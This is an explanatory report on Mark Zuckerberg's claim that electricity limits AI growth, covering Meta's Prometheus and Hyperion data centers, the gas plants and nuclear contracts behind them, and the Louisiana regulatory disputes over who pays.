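# Mark Zuckerberg and Meta on energy as the binding constraint for AI

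## What did Zuckerberg say about energy and AI, and why?

On 18 April 2024, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that companies building AI would run into limits on electricity before they ran out of good reasons to invest. Zuckerberg is the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and released the first of its Llama 3 language models the same day. He spent about six minutes on the prediction in the *Mark Zuckerberg* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked what the world would look like if AI progress continued at its current pace without bottlenecks. Meta has since begun building two very large computing sites, Prometheus in Ohio and Hyperion in Louisiana.

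People in the industry often say "energy" where an engineer would say "power". Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A data center drawing 1 GW around the clock for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 GW, roughly twice what New York City uses, so a 1 GW site would draw about a fifth as much as the city. Zuckerberg was worried about power in the engineer's sense, because he needed a very large supply in one place at every hour.

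AI companies use their chips mainly for training, which produces a model, and inference, which means running a trained model, for instance to answer a user's question. A training cluster is a group of chips linked closely enough to train one model together. Zuckerberg said that Meta's ratio of inference to training was probably much higher than that of most other AI companies, because so many people use its apps.

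The size of a training cluster depends on several inputs at once, and the scarcest one decides:

chips in the cluster = the smallest of (chips the company can buy, site power ÷ power per chip, budget ÷ cost per chip)

The binding constraint is the input that limits a cluster to the smallest size, and adding more of the other inputs won't help until that one increases. A company with money for 300,000 chips but a site with power for only 100,000 gets a cluster of 100,000. Which input is the constraint also depends on how far ahead one looks, since a company may be able to get more chips within a year but wait many years for a transmission line.

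### The order of the bottlenecks

Zuckerberg said that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, had been scarce for the past few years, and even companies with the money couldn't get as many as they wanted. By April 2024, he said, that shortage was easing, and many companies were thinking about spending heavily on construction. He said more spending would stop being worth it at some point, but "I actually think before we hit that, you're going to run into energy constraints."

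His reasons had more to do with government and time than with physics. Energy is heavily regulated. A large new power plant needs permits, and it may also need transmission lines across private or public land. Zuckerberg spoke of "many years of lead time" and said Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

Patel pressed him on whether energy was ultimately a money problem that a company with a trillion dollars could solve. "I think it's time," Zuckerberg answered. Most of the argument depends on that reply. If money could buy power quickly, electricity would be just another cost, and it would belong with the question of when investment stops paying off. Energy is a separate limit only to the extent that spending more doesn't shorten the wait.

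He also said that many data centers at the time drew 50 or 100 MW, and that a big one might draw 150 MW. He expected sites of 300 MW, 500 MW and 1 GW to come next. Nobody had built a 1 GW data center yet, and although he was sure somebody would, it was "not going to be next year". This is a fairly modest forecast, because it rules out only 2025.

A formula from Epoch AI's *Estimation* turns these megawatts into chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in computing, multiplies the rated power of a chip by the number of chips, then by an allowance for the rest of the server and the network, and then by the ratio of the whole building's power to that of its computing equipment. Meta was buying Nvidia's H100, which MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists at 700 watts. Epoch AI's allowance for other equipment is 1.82, and about 1.1 is a reasonable assumption for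 the building of a specialized AI site. That gives:

700 W × 1.82 × 1.1 ≈ 1,400 W, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip

Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, which it used for Llama 3 among other things. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, each cluster drew about 34 MW at its peak. One gigawatt would run about 700,000 H100s, or 29 clusters of this size. That number depends on how much power a site uses beyond its GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that a site full of newer Nvidia systems draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone. At that ratio, a gigawatt would run only about 585,000 H100s.

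Meta aimed to have 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and by the same arithmetic those chips alone would need about 490 MW. That power would have to be spread over several sites if 150 MW counted as a big one. The new difficulty was getting that much power to a single site. A 150 MW site could hold about 107,000 H100s, more than four times as many as either Llama 3 cluster, so the figures in the interview don't establish that power kept Meta's clusters small in April 2024.

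Some of the press coverage went further than Zuckerberg had. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported that he had "confirmed that energy constraints have become the largest bottleneck" for AI data centers. In the transcript, he predicts that energy will be the next bottleneck, after chips and before capital, but does not call it the largest. His sentence about building bigger clusters if Meta could get the energy does lean towards the stronger reading, because it is in the present tense. Data Center Dynamics also cited as evidence Meta's decision in late 2022 to scrap facilities it was developing, but by its own account Meta did that to switch to a new design for AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI GPU bottleneck has eased, but now power will constrain AI growth* stayed closer to the transcript and called energy the industry's next bottleneck. The distinction matters when checking the claim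 against events, because the prediction could be right even if energy was not yet the main limit in 2024.

### Does the power have to be in one place?

Patel objected that a company doesn't need a gigawatt site if it can train one model across several locations. Zuckerberg called this "a big question" and answered indirectly. He thought that much of what people call training might in future be inference, with a model generating synthetic data to train the next model, but he didn't know how large that share would be.

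He didn't say what this means for power, but it seems to support Patel's point. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so distance between them slows training. Chips that generate data can work separately, so a company could run them wherever it finds a spare 100 MW and collect the output later.

Meta soon began spreading training out, at least across buildings. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Meta network engineers, describes the Llama 4 cluster as more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. At the H100 rate, the cluster would need about 140 MW, close to what Zuckerberg had called a big data center. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, expects gigawatt clusters to span several data centers and possibly several regions, though operators will need new techniques to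 handle hardware failures and delays between distant parts. Spreading a cluster out makes each grid connection smaller but doesn't reduce the total power needed. IFP still considers power the main technological barrier to building in the United States in particular, because shortages of memory and chip packaging affect all countries alike.

### From slow construction to gradual progress

Zuckerberg also thought physical constraints made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, which he said some people fear. In the 2024 interview, he said people would "have time to acclimate a bit". Patel later suggested that a model could produce good data, train on it, get smarter and then produce better data. Zuckerberg allowed that this could work within the limits of a model's architecture, but said that software runs on chips and that the energy available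 for inference would limit how big models could be. "I don't think the runaway case is a particularly likely one," he said.

A year later, on 29 April 2025, Patel put the opposing case more fully in the second *Mark Zuckerberg* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that once AI can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers, companies could run millions of copies, which might repeat the improvement from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. This would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Zuckerberg found the idea "pretty compelling" and guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) quote the word "compelling" and present him as one of the insiders who think such an explosion is close, but they leave out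 the rest of his answer.

Zuckerberg also argued that construction would slow a fast takeoff. For a gigawatt cluster, he said, Nvidia needs time to stabilize each new generation of its systems, and then the company building the cluster has to work out the networking, put up the building, get the permits and find the energy. Both gas turbines and renewables depend on supply chains. He said that solving one bottleneck leads to another. Energy is only one of several slow steps in this argument, a smaller role than he gave it in 2024, and that is probably a sounder basis for his conclusion. He also worried that slow construction would hurt the United States in competition with China, which was bringing more power online. He thought the United States would be at a significant disadvantage unless it made data centers and power plants easier to build.

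His best example was a Meta project to automate experiments on how it ranks ads, in which software would study every past test and its result, then propose new ones. The team found that it already had more good ideas than it could try, because it was short of both computing power and users to test on. Meta has 3.5 billion users, but each experiment needs hundreds of thousands or millions of them to give a significant result. An AI would therefore help only once its proposals were better than the best ones the team was already running, which Zuckerberg expected to happen fairly soon.

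The example is only partial evidence about AI research. The ads team was short of both chips and users to test on, but a laboratory testing a new training method needs only the chips. Neither shortage was of electricity. The general point still applies to AI research, since having many more ideas makes testing them the bottleneck.

### Can better software get round the wait?

Slow construction doesn't necessarily mean gradual AI progress, because capability depends on both how much computing goes into a model and how efficiently the software uses it, and only the amount of computing is limited by how fast power plants are built. Researchers often multiply the two factors together and call the product "effective compute".

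The second has been growing fast, but the rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At ten times a year, reaching the same capability takes a tenth as much computing as it did the year before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has central estimates of four or five times a year in a comparison based on two Llama model families, also with wide error ranges. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for the narrower task of matching a level an earlier model has reached. Suppose a company waits three years for power and adds no chips in the meantime. Its effective compute still grows 27-fold if efficiency triples every year, and a thousandfold if efficiency grows ten times a year.

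Recent history has examples of this. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because the company concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. So a change of method sped things up, without anyone first waiting for a gigawatt. (Reasoning models do need more computing each time they run, so part of the electricity bill comes back later.)

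A serious reply in Zuckerberg's favor is that efficiency gains may themselves depend on bigger clusters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much extra computing it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested this way accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at different scales. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose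 benefits increase as computing grows: the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data.

If that is right, a company that can't get power has less compute and also gains less from new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is fixed, raising A above T adds nothing. The real constraint is unlikely to be so strict. Epoch AI's February 2026 article points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on tiny models and extrapolated about five orders of magnitude, and that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because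 compute was growing. In a power shortage, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms suited to smaller scale.

Research also uses computing before any final training run begins. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs also took a minority of this compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. This is the ads team's problem on a larger scale. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

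How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can stand in for experiments. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement in algorithms as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labor, human or artificial. θ is a scaling factor, φ captures whether new ideas get harder to find, and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Inside F is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor replaces compute. If σ is above 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the AI researchers end up waiting for chips, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. In that case progress would run away even with a constant number of human researchers, and Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

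They then tried to estimate σ from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 and got opposite results. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, which means that labor easily replaces compute. When they counted the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, σ was −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that labor can't replace experiments at all. They had only 27 observations and no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption in effect holds the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) modeled how AI might replace human researchers and left bottlenecks in training and experimental compute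 to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues don't choose between the two answers. They estimate that progress would accelerate without more computing or people if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% or so more productive. Using Anthropic engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up, which is probably too high, they get about 9%. On this estimate the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though it has been getting stronger, and they list power among the possible limits on the growth of computing. Zuckerberg's skepticism about an overnight leap fits that result reasonably well. But the threshold assumes no new chips, so if AI research crosses it, years of waiting for permits and transmission lines would not be enough to keep progress gradual.

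## How is Meta getting power for Prometheus and Hyperion?

On 14 July 2025, Zuckerberg announced in a social media post that Prometheus would come online in 2026 and that Hyperion could grow to 5 GW over several years. According to Verdict, he also said that Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI data centers. Prometheus is in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta already had data centers with grid connections and added power from whatever sources it could find. Hyperion is being built on empty land in Richland Parish, in rural northeast Louisiana, where Meta is relying on Entergy, the state's largest utility, to build ten gas plants.

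### Prometheus: power from several places at once

Meta broke ground on its first New Albany data center in 2017. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an account by Meta's own engineers, reports that the site was still running ordinary web traffic two years ago. Reusing the site for Prometheus gave Meta land, buildings and working substations from the start.

*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta then saved more time by starting to put GPUs in "tents", light structures with prefabricated power and cooling modules. The tents took electricity from substations already on the site and had none of the usual diesel backup generators. Patel (Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host) and his colleagues thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. A training run can survive a shutdown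 because it can restart from its last saved state, but a service that billions of people use could not. In the second half of 2024, Meta also signed advance leases with other companies for more capacity than any other large cloud operator did, mostly in Ohio.

Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* counts five traditional buildings and seven tents on Meta's 740 acres, with the tents providing about a third of the floor space. Epoch AI, which also includes the leased sites, calls Prometheus a patchwork that runs the full length of the New Albany business park.

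When the local grid couldn't meet its demand, Meta turned to on-site generation, meaning power plants at or beside a data center that supply it directly. It now has two gas plants there, Socrates South and Socrates North, each rated at 200 MW. The builder and operator is a subsidiary of Williams, a gas pipeline company, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025). Sidecat, a Meta affiliate, uses the electricity. The contract lasts ten years, with an option to extend, according to Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*.

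Neither plant connects to the grid, so Meta didn't have to wait for a transmission line, but it also can't draw on the grid in those buildings if a machine fails. That is probably why each plant has batteries and 30 fairly small turbines and piston engines. Each plant's turbines and engines can produce up to 258 MW together, so a few can stop for repairs while the others still deliver 200 MW. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that each plant has about 86 MW of batteries.

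In the first quarter of 2025, Williams applied for permission to build Socrates South, and the state approved it on 9 June. The state approved Socrates North on 18 September, according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025). Work on each plant began the month it was approved. On 3 August 2026, Williams (2026) reported that the first phase was complete. By 2 November, the whole project was running ahead of schedule, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Williams Companies Beats Q3 2026 Revenue by 10%, Eyes Upper EBITDA Range* (2026).

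So each plant went from approval to power in less than 14 months. This is good evidence against Zuckerberg's 2024 answer that the problem was time and not money, since Meta paid for a quicker kind of plant and got 400 MW in under two years. It isn't decisive, because 400 MW is well short of a gigawatt, and small turbines and engines generally burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern plant. The campus still needs the grid for its other buildings. (Meta's nuclear contracts will supply the grids that serve Prometheus, as World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* explains, and not the site directly.)

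### Joining the buildings into one cluster

Power in a dozen separate buildings is only useful for training a large model if the chips in them can work together. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) explains how the company connects them. The GPUs in each building exchange data over a local network, and Meta joins these networks with a further layer of switches, which it calls backend aggregation. This layer has to connect two kinds of local network, one that schedules traffic before sending it and one that doesn't. Meta can then place chips wherever a building has spare power and still use them for one training run.

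In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that the first phase of Prometheus was complete. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings were running, connected by miles of fiber and "functioning as a single machine". Meta had used them to train its Muse models, including its new frontier model, Muse Wonder, and planned to expand to about 1 million GPUs.

Hardware failures had been one of the doubts about clusters this large. The Muse Wonder runs averaged one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours, which with 100,000 GPUs would mean one about every 28 minutes. Meta says that more than 85% of the time in the first stage of training still went to useful work, and more than 90% in the later reinforcement learning. These figures cover every kind of interruption, so they don't isolate what Meta loses by spreading the chips out, but they show that the loss is small enough to train a frontier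 model. For Prometheus at least, Dwarkesh Patel was right that the power needn't all be in one building, though the buildings are still close together.

### How much power does Prometheus use?

Meta hasn't given a figure for current use in these accounts, but its hardware allows a rough estimate. Many of the chips are Nvidia GB200s. A standard GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts at full load. With the same 10% allowance for the building as before:

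120 kW ÷ 72 × 1.1 ≈ 1.8 kW per GPU

Meta's version of the rack has one CPU for each GPU, while the standard rack has one for every two, so 2 kW per GPU is a reasonable round estimate. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would need 400 MW and 300,000 would need 600 MW.

Epoch AI gets a similar result with a different method. It uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that Prometheus can power 471 MW of computing equipment, or about 520 MW with the building allowance. That would be enough for roughly 260,000 GB200s. The site may draw less than its estimated capacity at any given time, and no metered figure appears to be public.

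The planned million GPUs would need 2 GW at 2 kW each. But in February 2026 Meta put the finished cluster's capacity at 1 GW, and Epoch AI projects 1,022 MW of computing equipment by the third quarter of 2028. Meta may have enlarged the plan, or it may be counting chips at other sites, since Lee and colleagues call the million GPUs "distributed".

According to TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan*, Zuckerberg cited a report in his July 2025 post that Meta would probably be the first AI lab with a cluster above 1 GW. Meta brought Prometheus online in 2026, as he promised, but apparently at about half that size. Cleanview thinks another company probably reached a gigawatt first.

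### Hyperion: ten gas plants for one customer

In October 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the elected body that regulates the state's utilities, for permission to build three gas plants for the site with a combined output of 2,262 MW. According to Epoch AI, Meta started clearing land on 20 December 2024, eight months before the commission approved the plants on 20 August 2025. Two of the plants should start up in late 2028.

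In March 2026, Entergy announced a second and much larger agreement with Meta. It includes:

- seven more gas plants, with a combined output of over 5,200 MW
- about 240 miles of 500-kilovolt transmission line, linking south Louisiana to the north of the state and to Arkansas
- batteries at three locations
- money from Meta towards up to 2,500 MW of new renewable power
- uprates, which are changes that raise the output of existing nuclear plants.

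At the time, Meta said only that Hyperion had the "potential" to reach 5 GW and that Entergy's filing was one of several things an expansion would need. In July 2026, Meta confirmed the 5 GW plan and put the investment at over $50 billion.

None of this is running yet. The first two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and Epoch AI still estimated the site's computing power at zero after reviewing images from September. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the site to have more than 1.5 GW of computing by the end of 2027. If Meta comes close to that date, the first buildings will have to run on Entergy's existing grid for about a year.

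The ten plants would have a combined output of about 7.5 GW, 50% more than the 5 GW of computing. Entergy's announcement doesn't explain the difference, but most of it looks like ordinary utility planning. If the 5 GW refers to computing equipment alone, cooling and other building loads could raise the total to 5.5 GW. Power plants also need maintenance, sometimes break down, and produce less in hot weather, when cooling needs are highest. The ten plants average about 750 MW each, so with two out of service the rest could supply about 6 GW, which leaves a fairly thin margin on a hot day. The Socrates plants have a similar allowance, with 258 MW of equipment for each 200 MW of rated output. Hyperion will also have a grid connection, so Entergy can cover some shortfalls from other plants and sell Meta's unused power to other customers.

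Renewables would replace little of this gas. Entergy describes the 2,500 MW of renewables as mostly or entirely solar. Solar farms typically produce about a quarter of their maximum output, so these might average 600 MW over a year and supply nothing at night.

### Did permits or construction take longer?

Zuckerberg's 2024 argument relied heavily on regulation, so it is worth separating the wait for permission from the time it takes to build.

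| Gas plants | Output | Application to approval | Approval to power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South, Ohio | 200 MW | 2 to 5 months | under 14 months |
| Socrates North, Ohio | 200 MW | under 9 months | under 14 months |
| Hyperion, three plants | 2,262 MW | 10 months | more than 3 years for the first two |
| Hyperion, seven plants | over 5,200 MW | about 8 months, if the commission approves them on 16 December 2026 | unknown |

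Construction takes longer than approval in every case where both can be measured, and about four times as long for Hyperion's first three plants, so faster permits would save much less time than faster construction. If Louisiana had approved those plants on the day Entergy applied, and everything else took the same amount of time, they would be due to start up in early 2028 instead of late 2028. These timelines fit Zuckerberg's 2025 comments about gas turbine supply chains better than his earlier emphasis on permits.

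These permit times may not be typical, though, because officials in both states wanted the projects and Louisiana changed its procedure to speed up the seven plants. The table also leaves out the transmission lines, and the conflict with landowners over them is only beginning.

### Who pays, and who takes the risk?

Meta and Entergy say that Meta will pay the full cost of serving the data center and that other customers will benefit. Entergy puts the benefit at $2.65 billion: $650 million from the first agreement and about $2 billion over 20 years from the second. Meta would help cover fixed costs, such as storm repairs and stronger power lines, that other customers would otherwise pay for. Entergy Louisiana has 1.1 million customers, including businesses, so the $2 billion averages about $90 a year for each. The saving is relative to what bills would otherwise have been, so bills could still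 rise. Meta is also contributing $120 million to a bill assistance program and $140 million to energy efficiency for vulnerable customers.

Consumer and environmental groups are mainly worried about who will pay for the plants later. Meta agreed to cover the full annual cost of the first three for 15 years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Environmental groups move to block power supply*, but the plants should last 30 years. Earthjustice, a nonprofit law firm that represents several of the groups, warns in *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* that households will pay for the remaining years if the data center closes early. It argues that Meta's financing deal for the site makes an early exit easier, but the commission declined to investigate the deal.

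The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025) describes the first three plants as billion-dollar projects. If customers pay off the total of roughly $3 billion in equal parts over 30 years, they will still owe about $1.5 billion after 15, more than twice the $650 million benefit from the first agreement. Households would lose that money only if Meta left and Entergy had no other use for the plants. In a state with growing demand for electricity, three plants half paid for by someone else could be a bargain. Ten plants would be much harder to absorb, because few other customers could use several gigawatts.

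Who pays for transmission is a separate dispute. Earthjustice says all of Entergy's customers will pay more than half a billion dollars for lines that serve only the data center, while Entergy says Meta will pay for transmission. Both statements could be true, because Earthjustice is writing about the first three plants and Entergy about the March 2026 agreement.

Meta seems to be paying most of the cost while its contracts last, but the groups have a strong point about the years after that. The size of the risk depends on how much power Meta will use and for how long, and outsiders have had little success in finding out. Meta had not been required to take part in the case when the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, asked the commission in March 2025 to make the company share information about the project or else dismiss Entergy's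 application.

The question arose again over the seven new plants, when an independent judge recommended that information on jobs and power demand be available by subpoena. The commission rejected this by three votes to one on 12 August 2026 (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). In an opinion article, *Meta hides data center info*, Arbaje (2026) argues that Meta is keeping this information secret while moving more of the risk onto Entergy's customers. Companies have some reason to hide their expansion plans from competitors, but without a demand forecast the public has no good way to check the promised savings.

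### The fast-track rule and the December vote

In Louisiana, an administrative law judge normally hears the evidence on a proposed power plant and makes a recommendation before the commissioners vote. A new rule, which Entergy calls the Lightning Amendment, shortens this process for large projects. In April 2026 the commission voted four to one to let Entergy skip the judge's formal recommendation on the seven plants, according to Development Docket (2026), which summarized reports from two local newspapers.

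Three groups are challenging the plants. An Earthjustice attorney told the Louisiana Radio Network that the timetable leaves them too little time to analyze the evidence and the long-term effects. The complaint is reasonable, because the application covers more than twice the capacity of the one the commission took ten months to review in 2025.

The commission's independence has also come into question. The day before the August vote, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that an Entergy vice president had twice written or edited commissioners' motions in support of projects for Meta and the carmaker Hyundai. That goes further than arguing for a decision, which utilities do routinely.

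In November, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy wants their land for Meta's power lines* that landowners were also suing the commission over the way it sped up approvals. They say Entergy has threatened to use eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for public use in return for payment, to build lines for Meta. Zuckerberg described a similar problem in 2024, when he mentioned transmission lines across private land. Faster approvals have not solved it and have given opponents new grounds to sue.

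The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026. On 2 December, Hawkins (2026), in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, reported that Louisiana groups had asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted the fast-track rule without telling the public. If the judge agrees, or the commissioners vote no, Entergy can still build the three plants it already has permission for. Their 2,262 MW would roughly cover the 2,064 MW of computing equipment plus the building allowance that Epoch AI's current projection for Hyperion implies, with nothing in reserve. The rest of the 5 GW depends on plants not yet approved.

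## What came of Meta's request for nuclear power?

On 3 December 2024, less than three weeks before it began clearing land for Hyperion, Meta asked nuclear developers for proposals to build 1 to 4 GW of new capacity in the United States. It wanted the first power in the early 2030s. Thirteen months later it announced agreements for "up to 6.6 GW" by 2035. A third of that total comes from two reactors that were already running, and most of the rest depends on reactors that have not been built yet.

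Meta had first planned to build an AI data center beside an existing nuclear plant. According to press reports in November 2024, the discovery of a rare bee species on the land helped to stop the project. A month later, Data Center Dynamics (2024) mentioned the project and described the request as Meta's second attempt to get into nuclear power.

Developers had until 3 January 2025 to apply and until 7 February to send initial proposals. Meta would consider both large and small reactors, and a spokesperson said the power would support its data centers as a whole rather than particular sites, according to ESG Dive. Meta wanted partners to handle everything from permits and financing to running the finished plants.

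Meta explained its approach in *Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation* (2024). Nuclear projects need more capital, take longer to develop and face more regulation than solar and wind projects, so Meta thought it had to get involved earlier. It also wanted developers to build several units, because repeating a design is the best chance of bringing the cost down quickly. Zuckerberg had described the same obstacles eight months before. Meta couldn't remove them with money, but by paying early it could at least get projects started sooner.

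### The four agreements

Meta signed the first nuclear contract while it was still considering the proposals. On 3 June 2025 it agreed to support the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years, starting in June 2027. The plant's owner, Constellation (2025), said the contract covers 1,121 MW, which appears to include a planned 30 MW increase in the plant's capacity.

The other three agreements followed on 9 January 2026. Vistra, a power company, signed 20-year contracts to sell Meta 2,176 MW from two working Ohio plants, Perry and Davis-Besse. Meta will also buy 433 MW from uprates, which increase a plant's output, at those plants and at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Deliveries from Perry should begin in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026). The uprates will be finished at one reactor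 each year from 2031 to 2034.

Oklo, which has yet to complete its first reactor, plans a campus of up to 1.2 GW in Pike County, Ohio, about 100 miles from Prometheus. Meta will pay for some of the electricity in advance, and Oklo will spend the money on fuel and the first phase, which it hopes to start up as early as 2030. It hopes to finish the campus by 2034. Nuclear News' *Meta's new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026) points out that the campus could have 16 reactors if they are the same size as the 75 MW one Oklo is building in Idaho.

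TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped found, has a 345 MW design called Natrium. Meta is funding early development of two units, with delivery as early as 2032. It also has an option on the energy from up to six more, which TerraPower would aim to deliver by 2035, but nobody has committed to building those six.

TerraPower (2026) also gives a higher figure of 4 GW for the eight units. Each plant stores heat in molten salt, which can raise its output to 500 MW for over five hours. But the heat comes from the same reactor, so storage changes when the plant delivers its electricity and doesn't increase the total over a day. Plans for an AI data center that runs around the clock should assume 345 MW per unit.

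### What is in the 6.6 GW?

Meta (2026) lists the parts of the January agreements, and they add up to the headline figure without Clinton:

| Source of power | Output | Share of total | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and Davis-Besse, already running | 2,176 MW | 33% | December 2026 and December 2027 |
| Uprates at three Vistra plants | 433 MW | 7% | 2031 to 2034 |
| Oklo campus | up to 1,200 MW | 18% | 2030 at the earliest |
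| First two TerraPower units | 690 MW | 11% | 2032 at the earliest |
| Six more TerraPower units (option) | 2,070 MW | 32% | by 2035 |
| Total | 6,569 MW | | |

The unbuilt reactors total 3,960 MW, almost exactly the top of the range Meta requested in 2024. The uprates bring the new capacity to about 4.4 GW, which on paper exceeds the request.

The total is smaller if one counts only reasonably firm capacity. Without the six optional units, new capacity falls to 2.3 GW, still within the range Meta sought. More than half of that is Oklo's campus, which would supply at most 1.2 GW. Meta has agreed to buy only 433 MW of new capacity through conventional contracts, all from uprates, or 463 MW if Clinton's uprate is included. Either figure is less than half of Meta's 1 GW minimum.

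Very little of the new power can arrive before 2030. Perry, Clinton and Davis-Besse will all start selling to Meta by the end of 2027, but they already supply the grid. Only Clinton's 30 MW addition might come before 2030, and Constellation's announcement gave no date for it. At the earlier estimate of 2 kilowatts per GPU, 30 MW would run 15,000 GPUs, and Prometheus already has hundreds of thousands. The two Socrates gas plants provide 13 times as much power as Clinton's addition would.

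### How the contracts work

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's output. When the plant feeds a shared grid, its electricity mixes with that of other plants, so it can't be sent specifically to the buyer. Vistra (2026) says the electricity from its three plants will continue to go to all users.

Clinton is the clearest case. Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA*, a law firm's explanation of the deal, describes it as a "virtual" agreement, in which Meta buys the plant's clean energy attributes and not the energy itself. The attributes let Meta count Clinton's output towards its goal of matching all its electricity use with clean power. A virtual agreement usually also protects the plant's owner against low prices:

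payment from buyer to owner = (agreed price − market price) × output

Suppose the agreed price is $70 per megawatt-hour. If the market price is $50, the owner sells the electricity for $50 and the buyer adds $20. If the market price rises to $90, the owner pays the buyer $20. Either way the owner receives $70, and this steady income makes it easier to borrow money for repairs and upgrades. Meta and Constellation haven't published their price, so the real terms may differ.

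In the Vistra contracts, Meta is buying both energy and capacity, which is a plant's commitment to be available when the grid needs it. PJM, the grid operator for Ohio and much of the eastern United States, pays for capacity separately from energy.

None of these contracts gives a data center a bigger connection to the grid. If the lines and substations around New Albany can't carry another 500 MW, buying the output of a reactor on Lake Erie doesn't help. Clinton isn't on the same regional grid as Prometheus. The contracts can increase a region's electricity supply over time, but they don't remove the local delays that led Meta to build its own gas plants.

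### Do they add any supply?

The main objection to buying existing output is that it adds no electricity to the grid. Suppose a new 1 GW data center opens in Ohio and its owner signs a contract for most of Perry's output. Perry was already producing that electricity, so some other plant has to generate the extra gigawatt. The owner can report that it uses nuclear power, even though the grid burns more gas or coal.

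Meta has accepted the principle behind this objection in its approach to renewables. It calls additionality, meaning that its money should add new projects to the grid, "a fundamental tenet" of that approach. Its purchases from the Perry, Davis-Besse and Clinton plants don't meet that standard if the plants would have kept running anyway.

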